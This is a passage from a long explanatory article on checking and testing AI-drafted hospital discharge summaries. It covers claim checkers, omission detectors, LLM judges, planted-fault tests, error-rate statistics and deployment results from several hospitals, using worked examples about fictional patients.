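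Part of the reason is that the model asked so few questions. Across the runs that allowed one, three and five questions, it asked 9,088 about notes, or about one per visit in each run. A five-word answer also can't restore a whole physical examination. On mock consultations where the researchers had replaced explicit facts with vague references, asking questions raised completeness from 67.7% to 74.0%, so it can work better when the gaps are few and specific.

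Completeness also gives every fact equal weight. If a model asked Mr Dunn's doctor, "Cardiology and gastroenterology disagree on restarting apixaban. What is the plan?", the answer "Hold until clinic review" would barely change the score, even though it would be the most important sentence in the discharge summary. A system that can ask only a few questions should use them on conflicts and gaps like this one.

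However, about 9% of the questions made the note or the codes worse. In 39% of these cases, the answer was already in the draft or transcript. In 40%, the reply added nothing new, but the model rewrote the text anyway and introduced an error. Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft unchanged after such a reply.

A real doctor would probably be a worse source than the simulated one, which had unlimited time and could consult the finished note. The doctor who discharges Mr Dunn may not have been on duty on 12 May, and may answer from the same copied line that misled the model. A useful question would therefore include the stop, its date and the later copies.

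## Checking the draft for unsupported statements and omissions

Retrieval can also help after the model has written a draft. Software splits the draft into claims, searches the patient's record for evidence about each one, and checks whether the record supports it. The workflow that Grolleau and colleagues tested at Stanford ended with a check of this kind. This search should be easier than the one done before drafting, because a claim such as "Mrs Hale should continue ramipril" names a drug and a decision to look for.

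### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a model's draft for Mrs Hale contains this paragraph: "Mrs Hale came in with pneumonia. Her kidney tests worsened on day three. She should continue ramipril and see a cardiologist in two weeks." The last sentence makes two claims, so the software has four to check.

| Claim | Evidence in the record | Verdict | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She came in with pneumonia | Admission note, 2 March | Supported | Keep |
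| Her kidney tests worsened on day three | Laboratory result, 4 March | Supported | Keep |
| She should continue ramipril | Ward-round note, 4 March: stopped because of worsening kidney tests | Contradicted | Correct |
| She should see a cardiologist in two weeks | No mention in hospital notes, 2 to 6 March | Not found | Remove, or ask the doctor |

The software can correct the claim about ramipril from the ward-round note. The record contains nothing it could use to correct the claim about the appointment, so it deletes that claim. After both changes, every statement in the paragraph agrees with the record, but the paragraph still doesn't mention the lung nodule.

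Each step can go wrong. If the software splits "Doctors stopped ramipril because her kidney tests worsened" into two facts, it may check both but not whether the test results were the reason for stopping the drug. *FactEHR*, a test of how well models split 2,168 clinical notes into single facts, found large differences between models. Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

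The search can also return the wrong evidence. The claim about continuing ramipril resembles the admission medicine list more than the note "ACE inhibitor held". If the search returns only the list, the claim will look supported. For drugs, it would be safer to retrieve every mention of the drug and every order for it, sorted by date. A "not found" result also does not prove that the record lacks supporting evidence, because that evidence may have ranked below the cut-off.

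### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a brief hospital course into simple statements and retrieves passages from the patient's notes for each. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, then assesses whether the notes support each statement. Clinicians labelled statements in the same way to provide a standard for comparison, and these are available as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

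VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, whereas the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is therefore better at this than the average clinician. But the first figure compares the system with a consensus, and the second compares clinicians with one another. If two clinicians each give the right verdict with probability p and make independent mistakes, then with two possible verdicts they agree with probability

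p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.885 when p is about 0.94, so clinicians who agree with each other 88.5% of the time could each be right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact. It seems fairer to say that VeriFact does about as well as a clinician, which is still valuable because few clinicians have time to trace every sentence of a draft.

Overall agreement with clinicians is also a poor measure of how many errors a checker catches. If the record supports 90% of the statements, a checker that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time. A hospital would need to know what share of the unsupported statements the checker finds and how often it flags supported statements.

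### What happens when software deletes a failed claim

Deleting an unsupported statement is the simplest fix, but it can remove the only mention of something important. *uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its own system. A chest X-ray report describes a small pneumothorax (a pocket of air around the lung) and a feeding tube that has slipped back into the oesophagus and needs to be advanced. The draft summary had four statements, one of which was "No pneumothorax". The system deleted three as unsupported, leaving only "Left basilar atelectasis" (a partial collapse at the base of the left lung) and no mention of the tube or the pneumothorax.

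Deleting "No pneumothorax" turned an inaccuracy into an omission, and the draft had already left out the feeding tube. The system has a further step to catch omissions, which compares key sentences in the source with key phrases in the summary and inserts the sentences that the summary doesn't cover. Here the summary was too short for this step to find any key phrases, so it added nothing and both omissions remained.

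Nagar and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a poor result, but the system did better overall. Two orthopaedic surgeons compared its summaries with those from GPT-4 prompted with examples. In difficult cases, where a summary had invented or missing information, they preferred the new system's version 46% of the time and GPT-4's 8% of the time. They judged both inadequate in 23% of these cases. These percentages could come from as few as 13 cases, so the preference is encouraging but not firmly established.

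### Revision guided by a detector

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026) tests revising unsupported statements instead of deleting them. Llama-3.1-8B wrote discharge instructions for patients from brief hospital courses. A detector listed the unsupported parts, the model revised them, and the detector checked the new version. This cycle repeated until the detector found nothing unsupported or the process reached a set limit.

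The researchers tried two detectors. One, MedCAT, recognises medical terms in the source and the draft and links them to standard vocabularies so that software can compare them. The other is a language model prompted with a list of error types. The researchers also paired first drafts with their revisions for preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better text in each pair. The trained model writes its instructions in a single pass, without a detector.

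Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each text counted the errors.

| Method | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies | Relevance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Training on doctors' own instructions | 50 | 7 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 3.95 |
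| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 3.90 |

Total errors fell from 29 with the prompt alone to 22 with the prompted detector and 15 with preference training. GPT-5, prompted without any of these methods, made 36. Preference training reduced only the hallucinations. Inaccuracies stayed at 8, so more than half of the remaining errors contradicted the source. Telling Mrs Hale to continue ramipril is an error of that kind. Revision with MedCAT removed nearly all the inaccuracies but did not reduce the number of hallucinations. The counts are small, but a hospital that looked only at the totals would miss this difference.

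Training on instructions written by doctors more than doubled the hallucinations, probably because doctors include things they know from outside the hospital course, so the model learns to add such details without a source.

It is less clear whether revision removed true content. The clinicians' relevance scores rose with every form of revision, which is some evidence that the important material was kept. But these scores reflect a general impression, and nobody counted the true statements that revision removed from each draft.

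### AgenticSum

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) divides the work among five components. The first selects a share of the note's sentences, the second drafts a summary from them, and the third checks the draft. The fourth rewrites the sentences that fail the check, and the fifth determines when to stop.

The checking component combines two signals. One is a prompt asking whether the full note explicitly supports each sentence. The other uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The score for a token is the share of this attention that falls on the source note:

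score = attention on the note / total attention

If 0.3 of the attention falls on the note and 0.7 on text the model has already written, the score is 0.3. A sentence with a low average score is suspect, because the model may have written it mainly as a continuation of its own text.

In a survey, 23 people compared original and revised summaries of three notes. The average hallucination severity rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.74 to 1.91 for a psychiatric note, from 3.91 to 2.09 for a heart and lung note, and from 4.13 to 1.96 for a cancer note. These are large improvements, but all three original summaries contained hallucinations, and most of the raters did not have a medical degree.

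The survey didn't measure what the revised summaries had lost, so an empty summary would have received the best possible rating. A small Llama model scored completeness separately, and gave AgenticSum 3.43 out of 5 on hospital notes, compared with 3.25 for Llama-3.2-3B without the extra components. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that their method does not address subtle omissions.

The design makes some omissions likely, because the component that rewrites sentences receives only the selected part of the note and can't restore a fact that the selection step dropped. The selection step is also questionable, because its published formula gives every sentence the same score. The formula adds up all the attention weights within a sentence and divides by the number of tokens and attention heads (the parallel sets of weights). Each token's weights add up to 1 in each head, so the result is always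 exactly 1. The software may calculate something different, but the formula is no reason to expect it to keep the important sentences.

Revision can also stop when a check flags no new sentences, even if a sentence flagged earlier is still in the summary. The software should then show the doctor any flagged sentences that remain.

### CuraView

*CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence against a graph of the patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and other data. For each sentence, it retrieves the 20 most relevant items and the items directly linked to them. A model then grades the evidence as explicit support, indirect support, no support or contradiction, and generates an explanation for the grade.

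The test used hospital courses from real discharge summaries with planted errors, such as an aspirin dose changed from 81 mg to 325 mg. It covered 1,103 sentences from 50 patients. The best version, a Qwen3-14B model trained on similar examples, found 90.9% of the planted contradictions. When it reported a contradiction, it was right 76.5% of the time.

That second figure would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because real drafts contain fewer contradictions. Suppose 40% of the test sentences contained one, the share that the software rewrites by default. The two results then imply that the model wrongly flagged about 19% of the other sentences. In 100 sentences with only two real contradictions, it would usually find both but also raise about 18 false alarms, and a doctor would soon stop reading the flags.

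Training seems to have mattered more than the graph in Ye and colleagues' comparison, although they credit much of the performance to the graph. Qwen3-Plus had an F1 score for all planted errors of 0.658 when it checked sentences with the graph and 0.639 when it used ordinary text passages. The trained 14B model scored 0.823 with the graph.

The system was also poor at recognising invented facts as such, with an F1 score of 0.11 for that type of error. Yet when Ye and colleagues applied it to 25 discharge summaries by Meditron-7B, a medical model, 38 of its 45 flags were for invented facts. No doctor checked those flags, so the reported finding that 29% of sentences contained hallucinations is unreliable.

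CuraView only flags sentences and doesn't delete them. But it wrongly flagged a sentence about intravenous fluids because the treatment had no separate entry in the structured data. A doctor who trusted the flag would have removed a treatment the patient received from the report. The software should also search the free-text notes before anyone deletes a statement marked "not found".

### Why omissions are harder to detect

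A checker can find unsupported statements by going through the claims in the draft. Omissions aren't in the draft, so to find them the checker has to go through the record, decide which facts belong in the report, and look for each one in the draft. Deciding which facts belong is a matter of judgement, and models don't do it consistently.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely pairs of models agreed when grading the importance of facts from consultations. Without written rules, one pair had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written rules, a different pair reached 0.66.

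The study, published in August 2026, tested whether LLM judges detect missing content. It used 500 pairs of consultation notes, each made up of a complete note and one with a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The judge scored both notes in each pair. A judge that always scored the flawed note lower would get 1, and one that guessed would get 0.5.

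Eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT model, scored from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A Gemini model showed the same pattern. Asking the judge to check for completeness as well as support made it flag more of the notes with omissions, but also many more of the complete ones.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
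| --- | --- | --- |
| Check support only | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Check support and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts, then check each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Do both steps in one prompt, with more reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods work because they break the question "Is anything missing?" into specific questions. A model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript. The checker then checks whether the note records each one, such as an allergy to clindamycin.

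When Fox and colleagues gave the ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall rating, its score for omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. The score was 0.79 when the judge instead gave a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list.

Averaging those verdicts would lose much of the gain. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowers the share covered by less than 3 percentage points, even if that fact is a serious allergy. The first of the two methods instead flags a note if any fact graded critical is missing. On notes set aside for testing, this rule found 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while an average with the same rate of false alarms found 7.6%.

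Even so, the better method missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission, though it found 59% of those missing a critical fact. Both methods almost always failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Less information is lost in these cases, but a doctor who reads only the allergy section could still miss an allergy that the note mentions under the treatment plan.

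The false-alarm rates also rose sharply on notes from commercial scribes. The separate checks flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no errors, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been right, because the earlier review could have missed omissions. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold for the single prompt, it found 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would need to set the threshold using its own notes.

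A system needs to check the draft's claims as well as look for missing facts. A coverage score can't detect an invented appointment, because adding one doesn't remove anything on the list of facts to include. The separate checks scored only 0.66 for added or altered content, well below the ordinary judges.

### OmitEHR

Listing every important fact is feasible for one consultation, but a hospital stay has far more text. OmitEHR (Lin and colleagues, November 2026) learns what matters from summaries that doctors have already written, so a language model doesn't have to process all of that text for each draft.

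The training data came from 2.9 million sentences in the notes for 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one American academic medical center. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor's brief hospital course and labelled its content as absent from it, indirectly reflected or directly stated. About 36% of the sentences fell into the last two groups. A much smaller model then learned to predict which sentences belonged to those groups, using their wording, the type of note, their position in the stay, how often they recur, and the surrounding text.

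For a new patient, this model scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the 100 highest. A language model then checks whether the draft covers each of them:

suspected omissions = top 100 sentences ∩ sentences the draft does not cover

The symbol ∩ means that a sentence must be in both groups. If the sentence about Mrs Hale's nodule ranked among the top 100 and her draft didn't mention it, the system would show that sentence to the doctor. Because the language model always checks 100 sentences, a longer record hardly changes the cost. One draft took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the model. Having a language model score every sentence cost about six times as much.

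Lin and colleagues also compared the two approaches in their review of 25 Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts. The two clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked suspected omissions from each system without knowing which system had found them.

| Result | OmitEHR | Language model scores every sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions per draft confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per draft confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
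| Drafts with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

This is good evidence that OmitEHR makes better use of a doctor's time when the doctor reviews ten suggestions. The two systems did about equally well when judged on the first suggestion alone. Most of the suggestions clinicians rejected were missing from the draft but not important enough to include, so judging importance was still the main difficulty.

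The review doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read each patient's full record, about 580 sentences on average. The 100 top-ranked sentences included only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini labelled as reflected in the doctor's summary, and 79% when a similar model looked only for directly stated content. A fact that appears only in the remaining sentences can't reach the coverage check. The share of facts lost is probably smaller than the share of sentences lost, because notes repeat facts. For the same reason, several confirmed omissions could describe one missing fact.

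A model that learns from past summaries picks up doctors' habits along with their judgement. If doctors at a hospital often forget to mention small lung nodules, the model will learn to leave them out. This is a realistic concern, since Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 clinician-written consultation notes they audited. A hospital could add fixed rules that summaries must always include certain items, such as scan findings that need follow-up, even if past summaries rarely mention them.

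### Errors that every check approves

All these checks compare the draft with the record, so they can't detect an error that both contain. Mr Dunn's doctors stopped his apixaban on 12 May, but his later morning notes still contain the copied line "continue". If the draft tells him to keep taking it, a claim checker may retrieve the note of 16 May and mark the statement as supported. An omission checker will also miss the error if it treats the repeated line as the important fact and finds it in the draft.

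Information outside the record causes the same problem. Mrs Hale's apixaban appears only in a letter that the hospital never received, so a claim checker has no statement about it to examine and OmitEHR has no sentence to rank. If she told a doctor about the drug during the final review and the doctor added it to the draft, the checker would report this true statement as "not found", and deleting it automatically would make the discharge summary less accurate.

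A citation can make a shared error more convincing. Suppose the draft links "continue apixaban" to Mr Dunn's note of 16 May. A doctor who opens the link will find those words in a recent note signed by a colleague. The citation gives the correct source, but the statement is false. Similarly, in the misattributed drug trials that Caruzzo and colleagues studied, a genuine citation could accompany a result for the wrong drug.

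Citations would be more useful if they showed where a statement first appeared. A label such as "Copied from the admission note of 10 May" would give the doctor a reason to look further. For statements about drugs, a claim checker could also apply the stricter sufficiency check, which looks for an order or a dose to support a line such as "continue".

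## Testing a system before and during hospital use

No checker catches every error, so a hospital also needs to measure how often its complete system writes a wrong or incomplete report. Published studies often leave out the most useful tests. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health care studies of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), counted how many included each of these tests.

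| What the study tested | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Retrieval, separately from the final text | 47 (29.9%) |
| Safety, as a formal outcome | 45 (28.7%) |
| Single claims, sentences or citations against the retrieved evidence | 22 (14.0%) |
| Use by the intended users, in live care or after launch | 17 (10.8%) |
| Handling of contradictory evidence | 9 (5.7%) |

The evidence on clinical reports is even more limited, because only 24 of the studies generated summaries or reports and only 21 explicitly searched health records. People judged the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how closely the judges agreed. Six of the 27 studies of graph-based systems checked the quality of the graph.

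A study that scores only the final text can't show what caused an error. If Mrs Hale's discharge summary lacks her lung nodule, the search may have missed the scan report, or the model may have received the report but not used it, and the two faults need different repairs. The review suggests tests for each setting, from past records to live use, but describes them as considerations, not a validated checklist. Nobody has validated a full procedure for clinical reports either, though the gaps in the table suggest a sensible order for the work.

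### The same model with and without the safeguard

The test starts with perhaps 100 past patients, including some with very long stays or conflicting notes. It should exclude patients whose records the developers used to adjust the system. The same model writes each patient's report twice from the same instructions, once with the safeguard and once without. The version without the safeguard should receive the whole record if it fits in the context window. Otherwise, it should receive the newest notes that fit, since many hospitals would use those if they didn't have the safeguard.

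A test of a system that uses both retrieval and a structured summary needs to compare four versions: one with neither, one with only retrieval, one with only the summary, and one with both. Grolleau and colleagues rightly compared the same models with and without their workflow, but they didn't test its steps separately.

Pairing the reports also reveals new errors that an average would hide. Suppose 30 of 100 reports contain a serious error without the safeguard and 20 do with it. The safeguard might have removed the error from 15 reports and introduced one into 5 others. If the safeguard had no real effect, each of those 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the five new errors deserve a close look before anyone installs the system.

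In *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, Yesil (2026) reports that automated drafts reduced safety risks. Such a result could justify using a system, but a comparison with doctors would not show whether retrieval or a structured summary had contributed to it.

### Finding the stage that loses a fact

Before anyone reads a draft, clinicians should go through each record and list the facts that the report must contain. Grolleau and colleagues had physicians choose facts from the finished discharge summary and let them edit a model's suggestions. Working from the summary is quicker, but if the doctor who wrote it forgot the nodule, the list would probably lack it too. For some patients, someone should also ask the patient, the pharmacy or another hospital about facts missing from the record, such as Mrs Hale's use of apixaban.

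The hospital can then follow each fact through the system. These invented figures are for 100 patients with two required facts each.

| Stage | Facts still present | Lost at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for the reports | 200 | |
| In documents the software can reach | 190 | 10 |
| In the retrieved passages | 165 | 25 |
| In the structured summary | 155 | 10 |
| In the finished reports | 150 | 5 |

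The reports contain 75% of the required facts. A perfect report-writing model would raise this only to 77.5%, because the search and the earlier stages have already lost 45 facts. The hospital should work on the search first, which it could not have learned from a score for the finished reports alone.

A report sometimes contains a fact that is missing from the structured summary. The model may have guessed it, as with advice to return if a fever comes back. A correct guess should still count against the system, because guessing will also produce errors in other patients' reports.

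Reviewers can trace unsupported statements in the same way, by finding the earliest stage where each one appears. If the structured summary already lists ramipril as a current medicine, new instructions for the report-writing model won't help.

### The whole record as the standard

If the search misses the note recording that Mr Dunn's apixaban was stopped, a draft containing "continue apixaban" can agree with everything the model received. A reviewer who reads only the retrieved notes will approve the draft, and the system will appear perfectly faithful.

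Reviewers need to score each statement twice, against the retrieved text and against the whole record. If the retrieved text supports a statement but the record as a whole doesn't, the search probably caused the error. If neither supports it, the report-writing model probably made it up.

The second score takes a lot of work. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians took about 10 minutes to read a patient's notes, which had a median length of 2,971 words, and rate a summary of them. At that pace, the 58,662 words on file for the median emergency patient in Wisconsin would take more than three hours. A hospital could have reviewers search the chart for evidence about each statement in most cases, and read the whole chart in a smaller random sample.

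### Rating quality and harm

Croxford and colleagues developed PDSQI-9, a nine-item form for rating AI-written summaries of several notes. Raters judge whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible and succinct. They also judge whether it brings the facts together well enough to plan care, cites its sources properly and avoids stigmatizing language. Some items use a five-point scale and others a yes-or-no answer.

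The researchers tested the form on 200 summaries by GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. They told the models to put hallucinations and omissions into some of the summaries so that quality would vary widely. Seven physicians practised on shared examples and then completed 779 ratings. The form distinguished the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst ones came from the two smaller models, which the researchers had told to make mistakes.

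The physicians' reliability score was 0.867 out of 1, which is high. However, this figure describes the average of several raters, and a hospital may have only one for each draft. If the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.867, the standard formula for a single rater gives:

0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) ≈ 0.57

At least two clinicians should therefore rate the most important drafts, without knowing which version of the system wrote them. Long records need particular care because, as the notes became longer, the physicians scored thoroughness lower and disagreed more about it.

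PDSQI-9 does not replace a count of errors. Its accuracy item covers both hallucinations and inaccuracies, and a thoroughness score of 3 doesn't show which fact is missing or how much harm its absence could do. For each error, clinicians should separately grade how severe the harm could be and how likely it is if nobody corrects the draft. Leaving out Mrs Hale's nodule is unlikely to harm her next week, but it could delay a cancer diagnosis by a year.

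### Planting faults in the record

Once the system works on ordinary records, the hospital should test it on faulty ones. Testers copy some of the records, introduce one fault into each copy, and compare the draft the system writes from the copy with the one it wrote from the original record.

| Change to the copied record | Good result | Bad result | What the bad result shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
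| Remove the report of Mrs Hale's chest scan | The draft states that no scan report is available | The draft says the scan found only pneumonia | The system treats a missing document as a negative result |
| Add a note, dated the day Mr Dunn leaves, telling him to restart apixaban at once | The draft gives the conflicting advice with its dates and asks the doctor to decide | The draft presents one piece of advice as the agreed plan | The system hides disagreements |
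| Replace the retrieved passages with passages about another patient | The draft ignores them and abstains where it lacks evidence | The draft gives Mrs Hale the other patient's catheter | The system doesn't check whom a passage concerns |

Removing a document doesn't always remove the fact. If the draft still mentions the nodule, testers should look for a ward-round note that repeats it. If no remaining note does, the search index may still contain the deleted report. That would be a serious fault, because hospitals sometimes withdraw documents that staff filed under the wrong patient.

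The contradiction test needs a second run with the order of the two notes swapped in the prompt and their dates unchanged. If the draft follows whichever note comes last, the model is relying on position, and a different search ranking could reverse a patient's treatment.

For the third test, the substituted passages should contain something easy to recognise, such as an allergy that is not in the patient's own record, so that software can search hundreds of drafts for it. Idoko and colleagues ran this kind of test with mismatched X-ray reports, and nearly all the generated reports contained an unsupported finding.

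If the system writes a structured summary, testers should also change one of its fields, such as ramipril from "stopped" to "continue", without changing the record. A final check against the original notes should catch the change.

Models can produce different drafts from identical input, so each version of the input needs several runs. If a model omits a nodule from one draft in ten even when the scan report is present, a single omission after the report is removed is weak evidence that the missing report caused it.

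The failure rate in these tests differs from the rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how often real records contain contradictions. If the system fails to mention 40% of planted contradictions, and 10% of the hospital's real records contain a similar one, about 4% of its reports would leave out a contradiction. The hospital needs to estimate both percentages, and reviewing its own records is the only way to find out how many contain contradictions.

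Planting errors in finished drafts tests whether a checker or a human reviewer notices them, as in the work by Fox and colleagues on judges and omissions. It does not measure how often the system makes such errors.

### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers find hallucinations in 2 of 100 reports. The observed rate is 2%, but another 100 reports might easily have contained none or five. One common formula for a 95% interval is:

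(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of reports (100) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%. A hospital that writes 20,000 discharge summaries a year could therefore expect about 110 to 1,400 of them to contain a hallucination.

A system that makes serious errors can still produce a sample of reports without any. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 reports is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so finding none in 300 reports is still compatible with a rate near 1%, or 200 serious errors a year at the same hospital. The upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of reports.

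Ruling out a serious-error rate above 0.1% would require about 3,000 reports with no serious errors. Reading them at 10 minutes each would take 500 hours, and much longer for patients with long charts. Few hospitals will do that before they install a system, which is a good reason to keep testing afterwards. Both calculations also assume a random sample of independent reports. Reports on the same few patients or from one quiet ward provide less information.

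### Errors that doctors reported in use

MedAgentBrief, a workflow by Grolleau and colleagues, went into use at a Stanford hospital unit in August 2025. Every night for ten weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hospital-course drafts from the admission and progress notes, and 11 physicians received them by email. It wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text for 219 of those discharges (57%). In feedback on 100 summaries, physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

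Physicians also rated the harm that each draft could do if nobody edited it. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and potential for mild harm in 11, although they considered that harm unlikely in 9 of the 11. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110, so the 21 is probably a slip for 11.)

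The draft with the moderate rating described a patient's change from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It omitted that the patient had completed a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral drug was given to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk. The draft reported the change of drugs correctly, but without the reason for it, a reader could easily think the original infection still needed treatment.

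According to the study, as quoted by TechTarget, the omissions were "identifiable during physician review" and did not alter immediate decisions. Physicians can report only the omissions they identify, so the first claim is not evidence about omissions that nobody noticed.

There may have been more omissions than the general feedback revealed. In the earlier test, GPT-4o's drafts, produced with the same workflow, lacked about a third of the essential facts that physicians had chosen in advance. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well omit less than GPT-4o, and some of the missing facts may not have been in the notes. Still, reviewers can notice a missing fact much more easily when they have a prepared list than when they are asked for general feedback.

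Kahl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they collected feedback from ten physicians on 147 summaries written by Epic's chart-summary tool at UC San Diego. The feedback included 46 reports of omissions, 27 of problems with the token limit, 20 of confusing content and 5 of hallucinations, as well as 71 positive comments. Physicians thus reported omissions about nine times as often as hallucinations, and their complaints about token limits mean that missing context was a frequent problem too. Nobody compared the summaries with the full charts, so the counts include only what the physicians noticed and chose to mention.

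### Errors that software counted

In Stanford's ChatEHR, the user selects the types of data and a time range, and the software loads that part of the patient's record into the model's context window, without depending on passage retrieval. If the text is too long, the software splits it, has the model process the parts separately and combines the answers. The instructions require the model to use only the patient's notes and to indicate when they don't contain the answer.

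*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 719 summaries from the first three months of general use, which began in September 2025. It estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported statement. The averages were similar in a pilot two months earlier (0.74 and 1.75). Loading the patient's record and instructing the model to stick to it therefore did not prevent unsupported statements.

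A checking program adapted from VeriFact produced these numbers, and it could have missed the evidence for a true statement. For each part of a summary, it retrieved up to 200 passages of 500 characters (roughly 25,000 tokens in total), and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether they supported the text. About two-thirds of ChatEHR queries involved more than 120,000 tokens, so Gemini often received less than a quarter of what the summarizing model had received. The program checked only for unsupported statements, not omissions.

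People who reviewed the errors from the pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and misread care plans. Shah and colleagues had planned to identify factors associated with errors, but report only these types. It would be useful to know whether errors were more common when the software had to split the record, or when the data came from other hospitals. A hospital with a similar system could check this using the usage logs, which record the data sources and time range for every session.

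A study at Duke Health suggests that many such flags are false alarms. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes an agent that searches the record and links each claim to its source. The researchers also adapted VeriFact to check the agent's output, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. VeriFact flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies in 70 outputs.

The researchers then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand.

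| Judge's verdict | Claims | What the manual check found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 170 | All 170 supported |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 supported, 6 unsupported |

Two of the six unsupported claims were correct but lacked a proper citation, so only 4 of the 17 flags marked false content. The real errors included outdated information that a newer document contradicted, as in Mr Dunn's case. In several false alarms, the judge overlooked evidence that Scout correctly cited.

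If the same share of ChatEHR's flags were false, its average would fall from 2.33 unsupported statements per summary to about 0.8. This estimate is rough because the judges were different models and the Duke check covered only five patients. But the difference is large enough that hospitals should check a sample by hand before publishing an error rate from an LLM judge.

The sample should include claims that the judge approved. Finding no errors among 170 approved claims is encouraging, but the judge might still miss errors in up to about 1.8% of the claims it approves (by the rule of three, 3 divided by the sample size). The uncertainty is greater than this suggests because all 170 claims came from five outputs.

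### Why voluntary feedback misses errors

Most users give no feedback on what they read. Duke's users rated 277 of 6,641 interactions with Scout (4.2%), and about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback. In another Stanford pilot, described in *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries and commented on 124 (16%). Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that feedback on a European hospital's assistant also fell after it went from a one-month pilot to general use.

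The summaries with feedback may also be better than the rest. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. Suppose 20% of the used summaries and 50% of the unused ones had an important omission. The true rate would be:

(219 × 0.20 + 165 × 0.50) / 384 ≈ 33%

The feedback would give:

(88 × 0.20 + 12 × 0.50) / 100 ≈ 24%

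Even if the physicians reported every omission in those 100 summaries, the hospital would still underestimate the problem, because it had so little information about the drafts its doctors rejected.

Doctors also fail to notice errors, particularly in text that reads well. At NYU Langone Health, Small and colleagues had physicians revise hospital courses to meet a quality standard. The physicians changed 31.5% of the text in AI drafts and 44.8% in drafts written by physicians. Small and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that the AI drafts were better. But attending physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the ones that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Automation bias is the tendency to trust polished machine-written text and overlook its mistakes, so a low editing rate could mean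 either that a draft was good or that nobody read it carefully.

User satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a tool that doctors found easy to use even though it regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of the record. Users gave a thumbs-up to 73% of the rated ChatEHR answers that summarized a patient's history, but a doctor who reads a summary instead of the chart cannot easily tell what it left out.

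### Why these results don't isolate either safeguard

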